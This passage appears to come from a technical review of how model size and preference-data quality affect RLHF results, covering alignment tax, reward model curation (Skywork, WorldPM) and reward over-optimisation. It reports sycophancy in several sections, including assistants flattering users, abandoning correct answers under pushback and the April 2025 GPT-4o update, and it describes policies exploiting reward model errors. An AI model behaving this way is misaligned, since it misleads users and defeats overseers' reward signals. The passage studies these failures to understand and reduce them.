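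The researchers fine-tuned each model to behave as if the 14-conversation prompt were always present, then trained it with PPO, without having people write example answers for it to imitate. Training raised crowdworkers' ratings by a similar amount across model sizes, including models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. Bai and colleagues say that preference training improved helpfulness and harmlessness far more than simply making the models larger did.

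On benchmarks, by contrast, preference training lowered the scores of the small models, an effect known as an alignment tax, but raised the scores of those with 13 and 52 billion parameters, which the researchers call an alignment bonus. They averaged accuracy over seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, giving the model only the question. The effect changed from a loss to a gain somewhere around 10 billion parameters. Models that had first received extra training on Python code showed the same pattern on a programming test.

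The gain from preference training was modest, and probably came mostly from the models better understanding what the question asked for. When the researchers put solved examples before each question, the large models scored about the same with and without preference training. In the programming test, giving a suitable prompt to the 52-billion-parameter model without preference training worked slightly better than preference training did.

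Preference training made the large models more truthful on TruthfulQA, and the effect grew with size. This fits the InstructGPT study, where only the smallest model became less truthful. But preference training improved a large model slightly less than half as much as 50 examples improved a model without preference training.

The reason small models lost ability is less clear. Bai and colleagues mention one possible cause, which is that the comparisons came almost entirely from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so a small policy wrote answers unlike any the reward model had learned to judge. They also found small models harder to train stably. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since the sample conversations had also lowered small models' programming scores in 2021, when no feedback was involved. Larger networks are also known to forget less when trained further. Part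 of the apparent jump may come from the test format. The researchers listed the options in each multiple-choice question, which they found helps large models and hurts small ones.

The 10-billion-parameter threshold is therefore specific to these models and this training recipe. OpenAI mixed in pretraining text to limit the alignment tax even at 175 billion parameters, so size may not always remove it. Anthropic's small models were trained without that addition. Modern models are also trained on far more text per parameter, so a current 8-billion-parameter model might well behave more like Anthropic's larger ones.

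### Why a single exchange rate fails

A method's model-size equivalent can fall below 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenfold increase in parameters adds 5 points on a benchmark, and that preference training lowers a small model's score by 2 points and raises a large model's by 2. The training is then equivalent to shrinking the small model to 40% of its size and making the large one 2.5 times larger. A developer who tested the training only on the small model would conclude that it does harm. Bai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about large models from small ones in this way. When crowdworkers' ratings are the measure, the parallel lines suggest that the benefit hardly depends on model size.

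The factor also depends on the raters. When contractors compared prompted models in the 2021 experiments, ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of size up to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed from there to 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally good and blamed the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. When raters can't tell two sizes apart, the factor becomes meaninglessly large.

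In one narrow task, a few labeled examples made up for a large difference in model size. Bai and colleagues built a detector that flags unusual requests by comparing a model's internal activations with those for ordinary helpful conversations. They scored it by how often it ranked a harmful request as more unusual than an ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Without any harmful examples, the best detector used the 52-billion-parameter model and scored about 0.85. With ten harmful examples, a detector using the 13-million-parameter model, which is 4,000 times smaller, scored 0.86. The largest model still did better with the same ten examples, scoring 0.94.

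Reward models have no fixed exchange rate either. Their accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of both model size and the amount of data. For the helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the parameters about half a point. Going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters then adds about 6 points, as much as collecting 48 times more comparisons would.

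In OpenAI's Reddit study, doubling the data improved accuracy about as much as in Anthropic's chat experiments, but doubling the parameters helped more than three times as much as it did in those experiments. A developer relying on the Reddit figures would therefore spend more on larger models, while one relying on the chat figures would spend more on labels. When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, they found no simple formula for accuracy, because it changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. OpenAI's reward models covered that range, which may be why size seemed to matter so much in its study.

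Larger reward models were also less sensitive to how the researchers mixed the training data. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and a reward model trained only on one did worse than chance on the other. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4 percentage points for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5 points for the 52-billion-parameter model. A larger network can therefore compensate for some choices of method, but not for faults in the comparisons. The 52-billion-parameter reward model's worst mistakes on a separate test were all failures of honesty, in which it scored detailed, confident and subtly wrong answers above plain admissions of ignorance.

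### Sycophancy and model size

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found early evidence that larger models are more sycophantic. In their tests, invented users introduced themselves as holding a view, for example on politics or philosophy, and then asked a multiple-choice question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. This might be because larger models are better at working out what the user wants to hear, although knowing more could also make them less sycophantic.

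Most recent tests have found the opposite. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports how long models hold a position when the user keeps disagreeing, and how often they change it. Larger models held their positions longer and changed them less often. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better still, and OpenAI's o3-mini almost never gave in during debates.

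*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) gives the share of topics on which each of 17 models reversed its stance. Google's Gemma-2 did so on 51.7% of topics with 2 billion parameters and on 8.1% with 9 billion. Three Mistral models did so on 55.7% with 7 billion parameters, 47.3% with 12 billion and 16.0% with 24 billion. In both families the largest model reversed its stance far less often than the smallest. But the 9-billion Gemma also reversed its stance on fewer topics than the 24-billion Mistral, so differences in training can outweigh a more than twofold difference in size. The Mistral models may also differ from one another in training.

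*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared four open model families and found that larger models gave up correct answers less often when the user suggested a wrong one. But every model was less accurate when the user stated a wrong opinion than when the user offered none. Larger models also tended to grow more confident in their answers, even when they had just abandoned a correct one.

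The older and newer findings may both be right, because the tests differ. A larger model knows more facts, which should help it resist a user who is wrong about one. That knowledge doesn't help with questions of opinion, as in the tests by Perez and colleagues, and a better reading of the user's politics may even make the model more sycophantic. Models' rankings can also depend heavily on how sycophancy is defined. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that mainly measured agreement with users' factual claims, and as the least on one that measured excessive validation of how users see themselves. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), likewise concludes that the trend with size depends on the setting.

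Developers also changed how they trained models between 2022 and 2026, so the newer models differ from the older ones in more than size. Sycophancy did not fall steadily as models improved in general. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

### Comparisons that reward agreement

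Perez and colleagues suspected that human preference judgements were part of the cause. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in preference comparisons. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback, and found sycophancy in every one. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often dropped a correct answer when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

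The group then took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model using only these features correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and they also favoured truthful answers. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

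To see what happens when the two conflict, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They scored possible answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. The reward model usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, since the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a reward model. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

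Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including biased praise and repeating users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from an earlier model, two of the three forms they measured declined. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

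One of their experiments separates the effect of the feedback from that of model size. The researchers added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, and then scored the result with the same reward model. Best-of-N sampling with these scores consistently gave less sycophantic answers than sampling with the ordinary scores, although the policy and the reward model were the same size in both cases.

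More recent evidence comes from open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about personal choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. In four open training pipelines, post-training made the models more likely to agree with a choice the user claimed to have already made. The sharpest rise came during DPO in OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model. Compared with a neutral question, "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 19 percentage points before DPO and by 42 after it. Model size stayed fixed within each pipeline, so it can't explain the change. It isn't clear that agreeing about a cat's name does any harm, though, and the one-word answers leave out any reservations a model might have expressed.

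Training can also reduce sycophancy, but perhaps only in a narrow form. Parikh found that, compared with when a user asks neutrally, many newer commercial models agree less when the user ends with "right?" but more when the user states a preference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, agreed 28 points less in the first case and 48 points more in the second. If developers had trained only against "right?" requests, a test limited to those requests would make the problem look solved. Parikh can't tell whether model size contributes, because companies don't publish parameter counts and newer models are usually also more capable.

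*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says that earlier work had not fully explained how biased comparisons lead to a sycophantic policy. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, Shapira and Benade have since shown that whether preference training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparison data. On this view, preference training does not inherently favour flattery, and comparisons that penalised undeserved agreement would reduce it.

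### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy came from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

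OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, as Sharma and colleagues found in the comparisons they studied. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

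The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI released the new version partly because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI relied on for release decisions measured sycophancy. In this case, what raters preferred differed from alignment in the wider sense, and the product had a very large number of users.

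OpenAI attributes the change to training, not to a change in model size, and its updates to GPT-4o normally consist of new training on top of an existing model. The episode suggests that a company can make a model much more sycophantic in a single update by changing its feedback and other parts of its training, without changing its size. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal in particular, because several things changed at once, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the account is the developer's own. OpenAI tested each change separately, but those tests did not track sycophancy, so they could not have shown which change was responsible. To isolate the effect of users' ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them, keep everything else the same, and compare how sycophantic the two versions are.

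## Feedback quality against reward model size

A developer who wants a more accurate reward model can get better comparisons or train a larger network. Stiennon et al. and Bai et al. measured how much accuracy rises with more comparisons and with more parameters, but didn't vary how carefully people made the comparisons. Later researchers did, and one group reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on carefully selected comparisons performs better on average than the best earlier open 70-billion-parameter model.

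### The first Skywork models

The group at Skywork AI started with a much smaller dataset. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gathered about 378,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets and kept about 80,000. Most of the pool was synthetic conversations, from which they took mainly mathematics and code, favouring answers that larger models had written.

They compared this selection with the full pool and with a mixture of about 700,000 pairs that another group had assembled. On each dataset they trained two reward models, one from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and one from Gemma 2 (27 billion). They tested the models on *RewardBench* (2024), which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher in chat, reasoning and safety.

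| Training pairs | 8 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000, the other group's mixture | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000, the full pool | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000, selected | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Replacing the 700,000 pairs with the selected 80,000 added nearly 6 points at both sizes, while more than tripling the parameters added about 1. The two models also come from different companies, so they differ in more than size. Most of the gain from the new data came from using a different pool. Cutting that pool from 378,000 pairs to 80,000 added only 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger, which mainly shows that most of the pool was unnecessary. None of the seven alternative loss functions tested beat the Bradley–Terry loss, though six came within 1.5 points.

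Liu and colleagues weren't sure whether such high scores meant a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark. Their 2025 retest of the models supported this doubt. In the hardest part of RM-Bench, another reward model test, the worse answer has the more attractive style. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the better answer only 42% of the time, less often than guessing would.

### Curating 40 million pairs

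Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources for the next version, *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They kept 26 million and used them to train reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The curation has two stages, and people take part only in the first. A language model describes each pair: the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs and how to judge it. Human annotators then check some of the pairs against these notes. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They may consult language models on other points, but they make the final decision.

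The researchers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled and test it on the human-verified pairs. For every pair it gets wrong, they fetch eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. It gets a pair right when it gives the better answer a probability p above 0.5, and they then fetch 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up. A correct choice brings in four new pairs at 60% confidence and one at 95%. Several strong language models label the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts, and the researchers combine their votes. They repeat this process eight times and accumulate about a million pairs.

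The second stage filters the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs. Where the best model disagrees with a pair's original label, language models judge the pair again. The filter keeps a pair if its original label agrees with the model trained on human-verified pairs and with either the best model or the language models. The researchers also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. With the first Skywork 8-billion-parameter model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%.

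Fewer than 20 human annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgements for between $8,000 and $80,000, less than the $100,000 to $1 million that Lambert gives for typical preference data budgets. However, some of the authors labelled pairs without pay.

### The comparison with 70-billion-parameter models

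The table gives average scores on seven reward model benchmarks.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, the best earlier open model | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| First Skywork, Gemma | 27 billion | 71.2 |
| First Skywork, Llama | 8 billion | 69.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
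| Skywork V2, Llama | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Skywork V2, Llama | 8 billion | 85.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beats INF-ORM on five of the seven benchmarks and loses on both versions of RewardBench. Like the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3, this one is between a small model trained on new data and a large model trained on old data. Liu and colleagues expected larger models to gain more but didn't train any because of the cost, so the results don't show how well a 70-billion-parameter model would do with the new data.

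The two Llama models with 8 billion parameters allow a fairer test of the data because they start from the same network. The new comparisons raised the average score by 16.7 points. Among the new Llama models, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised it by 13.5 points, so on that trend, matching the gain from the better dataset would take about a 13-fold increase in size. The Qwen3 models gained only 8.4 points between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and on their trend it would take about a 170-fold increase. Both estimates depend on a few models, but size clearly still helped after the data had improved. The starting network also mattered, since the new Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat the Qwen3 model of the same size by 6.5 points.

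The new dataset was also about 300 times larger than the old one, so these figures alone don't show that curation was responsible. To separate the effects of size and curation, the researchers used an early version of the dataset to train reward models on the same growing set of pairs with different amounts of curation.

| Curation during the first stage | Average score after eight rounds |
|---|---|
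| None | 72.2 |
| Reward model and language models, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with reversed labels | 83.0 |

The scores had started between 70 and 73. More data barely helped until the researchers removed or corrected bad labels, and then it helped a lot. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage brought no improvement over the starting model. With curation, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best 70-billion-parameter one after about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of this version.

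Much of what Liu and colleagues gained from human feedback seems to have come from giving annotators the means to check the answers. In another experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a model's score from 71.0 to 71.4, which may not be a real gain because it is within the 0.6-point variation between the data samples. Labels from annotators who also saw the notes on each pair raised the score to 72.1, and labels from those who followed the full procedure, with search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2.

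### Choosing which answers to compare

Curation improves the labels on existing pairs, but a developer who generates new pairs can also choose which answers to compare. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common method in which a model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and one of the others becomes the rejected answer. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

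A larger N makes the chosen answers better, which widens the difference in scores that the reward model has to learn. The researchers analyse a simplified case in which the rejected answer is an independent random sample. For two answers, the target difference is

N × log(F₁ / F₂) + a term that stays bounded as N grows,

where F is the share of the model's answers that are no better than the one in question. If one answer is at the 90th percentile and the other at the median, each additional candidate adds about log(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59. Going from 2 candidates to 16 therefore adds about 8. A wide difference is easier to learn from few examples, because an error in the estimated scores is less likely to reverse the order.

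The disadvantage is that nearly all the chosen answers are then close to the best the model can write, so the data contains few comparisons between mediocre answers. In a synthetic experiment, N = 2 caught up with larger values of N at about 8,000 pairs, and at 131,000 pairs it was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8.

On real prompts, a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs built with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs built with N = 2. The smaller dataset needed 32,768 generated answers, twice as many as the larger one. If people judge two answers at a time, it would also need more labelling. A knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons to find the best of 16 answers, so the smaller dataset would need 30,720 judgements against 8,192 for the larger. Pukdee and colleagues write that such a tournament takes log₂ N comparisons, or four for 16 answers, but that is the number of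 rounds. The smaller dataset saves labelling time only if people can pick the best of 16 answers faster than they can make four ordinary comparisons, which seems plausible for images but unlikely for long written answers.

The most useful comparisons also depend on what the reward model is for. In a safety test, accuracy rose when the data included more low-scoring answers and fell when it included more high-scoring ones. The researchers had expected this, because a safety model has to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, and it learns little about that from choices between two excellent answers. Choosing the dataset by overall answer quality would therefore have produced a less accurate safety model.

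### Where more data required a larger model

Better data can only partly make up for a smaller model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, on the same set of about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. Because the models shared a family and training data, this is a cleaner test of size than the Skywork comparison.

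The team chose StackExchange after comparing the quality of data from three sites. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each site. The model scored 84.4 on RewardBench with StackExchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave a score of 83.3, although most of the benchmark isn't about mathematics.

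The team then tracked the models' losses on 12 test sets as the number of training pairs grew.

| Type of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting planted errors and answers that miss the point | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Objective: code, mathematics, knowledge and exact instructions | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improved throughout |
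| Subjective: choices by website users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

For the objective tests, Wang and colleagues conclude that some of the necessary abilities appear only in larger models. Forum votes can train a reward model to favour correct answers, but a small model may lack the knowledge to identify the correct solution to a hard problem, and so be unable to prefer it reliably.

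The subjective result is harder to explain. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than the other two, but there was no notable difference between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models. The researchers suspect that style hides a real improvement. The models relied heavily on length early in training. When people had chosen the longer answer, the model soon predicted this 82% of the time, but when they had chosen the shorter one, it started at only 57% and improved slowly. With more data and more parameters, the models paid less attention to length and formatting. If the people or models who labelled a test set favour long, well-formatted answers, a reward model that pays less attention to these features will score worse even if it judges the content better.

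To check this, the team adjusted the scores for length, lists, headings and bold text. The 72-billion-parameter model then beat the 7-billion one on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's choices, where it did slightly worse. Style seems to explain much of why size had appeared not to matter. It doesn't explain why more data failed to help, which the researchers leave open. On the set labelled by trained annotators, adjusting for style changed very little, and the models didn't improve with more data there either. Forum users may value different things from the people who labelled these tests.

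The Skywork results suggest that the data is part of the obstacle. On a test of users' votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, the first Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 62.2, and the new one with the same network scored 77.3. A large, curated dataset can improve subjective scores without a larger model. Some of this gain may come from training on similar votes, since a model that Liu and colleagues trained only on Arena votes did well on this test but poorly on average.

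The WorldPM experiments also show how the effects of data and model size depend on each other. The researchers took models with and without the forum training and fine-tuned them on either about 7,000 pairs from trained annotators or a mixture of about 800,000 pairs. The averages below cover their eight objective tests.

| Final training pairs | 7 billion, no forum data | 7 billion, with forum data | 72 billion, no forum data | 72 billion, with forum data |
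|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

Forum training raised the small model to the level of a model ten times its size when the final dataset had only 7,000 pairs, but closed less than a third of the gap when it had 800,000. Without forum training, the larger model gained 8.4 points from the bigger final dataset and the small model gained 5.1. For questions with right answers, good data and a large network therefore seem to work best together, and a small model's advantage from extra data may disappear once the large model gets enough data. The two final datasets also differ in content, so part of the difference may not be due to the amount of data.

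### Benchmark scores and trained policies

All of these scores measure whether a reward model picks the right answer from a prepared set, but developers want a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after preference training. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the benchmark's top 20 models used the same starting model or very similar training data, so the top of the ranking may have been little use to developers.

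*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts came from previously unreleased real conversations, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. On most of the test, the model must pick the one correct answer from four. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

Part of this drop comes from the format. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, compared with 50% for two. A model that scores the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. The lower scores therefore don't prove that the older scores were inflated. But the correlation between the two versions was weaker for models from outside groups than for those Malik and colleagues had trained, which suggests that some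 developers had tuned their models to the first version.

The Skywork result holds up on this test. The new Skywork model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 84.1, while the best models with 70 and 72 billion parameters scored 80.5 and 82.1. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, the best of which scored 72.8 with 8 billion parameters and 76.1 with 70 billion. The Skywork model used the same Llama network as their 8-billion-parameter model, so its different training added 11 points, while a nearly ninefold increase in size added about 3.

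The value of such a gain depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. The results on tests of mathematics, knowledge, coding and instruction following had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. The weakest produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that were almost equally good. With a decent reward model, PPO raised the policy's score on the downstream tests from 54.1 to about 60, roughly what DPO achieved on the same comparisons.

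Several high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different version of Llama than the policy had, or had been trained on different prompts. The contrast with best-of-N may arise because PPO changes the policy, so the reward model has to score answers increasingly unlike those it was trained on, which also creates a risk of over-optimisation. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

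Liu and colleagues found larger differences when they trained policies with their own reward models. The table gives average scores on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model used in training | Llama 3.1 policy, 8 billion | Qwen2.5 policy, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| First Skywork, 8 billion | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First Skywork, 27 billion | 34.4 | 49.0 |
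| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama, 8 billion | 40.9 | 52.3 |

A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on the new comparisons produced better policies than a 27-billion-parameter one trained on the old comparisons. This is the most direct evidence that better feedback made up for a smaller reward model. The Llama reward model also produced the best Qwen policy, so using different model families for the reward model and the policy doesn't always do harm. But the team drew its training prompts from its own preference data, which may have favoured the new reward models. The chat benchmarks also use language models as judges, while Malik and colleagues mostly used tests with checkable answers. The new reward models may have improved the way policies answer more than their abilities.

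### Larger models behind the feedback

In most of these comparisons, the better feedback came partly from much larger models. Language models wrote prompts or answers in over 99% of Skywork's 40 million pairs. The models that labelled pairs included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Llama models with 70 billion parameters and, later, Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion. The human annotators could consult such models too. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that beats a 70-billion-parameter one after this training has therefore benefited from models much larger than itself.

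Liu and colleagues tested the labelling models as reward models. Together they averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on data they helped label, which needs far less computation per judgement. The small model was better at predicting people's preferences and was less swayed by style, but it hadn't fully learned to judge correctness as well as the labelling models, scoring 83.4 against their 89.6 on one test.

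The large models explain only part of the gain. Without human guidance, they filtered the data much less effectively, as the 74.2 in the curation experiment shows. On objective pairs, they agreed with the human-verified labels 75% of the time on their own, and 93% of the time with human guidance and similar verified examples in the prompt. People without language models agreed 81% of the time. The verified labels came from people who could use such tools, which may favour the combined method. Still, it seems neither the large models nor the annotators would have done as well alone.

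The model that labels the training pairs can be smaller than the model that learns from them. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, labeled almost three quarters of the pairs in the first Skywork dataset. The 27-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset scored 93.8 on RewardBench, above ArmoRM's 90.8. But Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters had written nearly all the answers in the pairs that ArmoRM labeled, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had supplied more than half of the labels in the 700,000-pair mixture that ArmoRM learned from.

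Zephyr-7B, a chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023, shows the same problem for a policy. The developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on conversations generated by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO to about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had scored. For each prompt, they paired the best answer with a random one of the other three, which is the best-of-N method with N = 4. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, while Llama-2-Chat-70B scored 6.86. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta had trained the reward models for Llama-2-Chat-70B on about 2.9 million preference pairs.

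GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr and also judged the answers on MT-Bench, so this result may overstate how far better feedback can make up for a tenfold difference in size. On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also judged, the Llama model scored slightly higher. The two models also started from different networks, and Mistral's was unusually strong for its size. Zephyr is good evidence that a small model can learn to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly, but it can't show how much of that would have been possible with human labels or a small judge.

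Lee and colleagues came closer to separating these factors in *RLAIF*, a 2023 Google study. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts, using comparisons made by either people or the largest version. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from a supervised fine-tuned model 71% of the time, and summaries from the model trained with human feedback 73% of the time. Larger AI labellers agreed with human choices more often, at 78% for the largest version, 74% for a smaller one and 63% for the smallest.

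Labeller size had a much smaller effect on the trained policy. When the labeller was the same size as the policy, raters still preferred the policy's summaries to those from supervised fine-tuning 68% of the time, only 3 points less than with the largest labeller. But summaries are fairly easy to check against the post, and a small labeller would probably do much worse on difficult code or science questions, where even the 7-billion-parameter WorldPM model got worse with more training data.

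For a company that runs a small model, the teacher's size matters only during training, because the deployed model runs without the teacher. It matters more to a laboratory training the largest model available, which has no larger teacher to learn from. The same-size result and the gains from careful human checking are more relevant to that laboratory than Zephyr's score.

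## Reward model size, preference data and over-optimisation

A policy trained against a reward model usually improves at first, because most of what the reward model has learned is correct. Over-optimisation begins when the policy produces answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. A larger reward model and more comparisons both delay this, so the effects of network size and data can also be compared by how much each delays over-optimisation.

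### Why quality rises and then falls

Random errors in the score explain part of the problem. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an unrelated random error. The answers with the highest scores then tend to be good answers with lucky errors. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the share of an increase in score that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

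If the two vary equally, half of any rise in the score is a real improvement in quality, so quality never gets worse as the score rises.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model learns to favour length, even when answers are already far too long. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe both effects and expect errors of this kind to cause most of the decline in their experiments at OpenAI.

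The researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges, because asking people to judge every stage of every training run would have cost too much. This model, called the gold reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

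One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A 12-million-parameter proxy rated "A sponge" the best of 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When there were 100 answers, it rated a description of a tornado the best, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34.

### The two curves

Results for single prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score was then

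best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the proxy's errors use it up. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The researchers found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exactly right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

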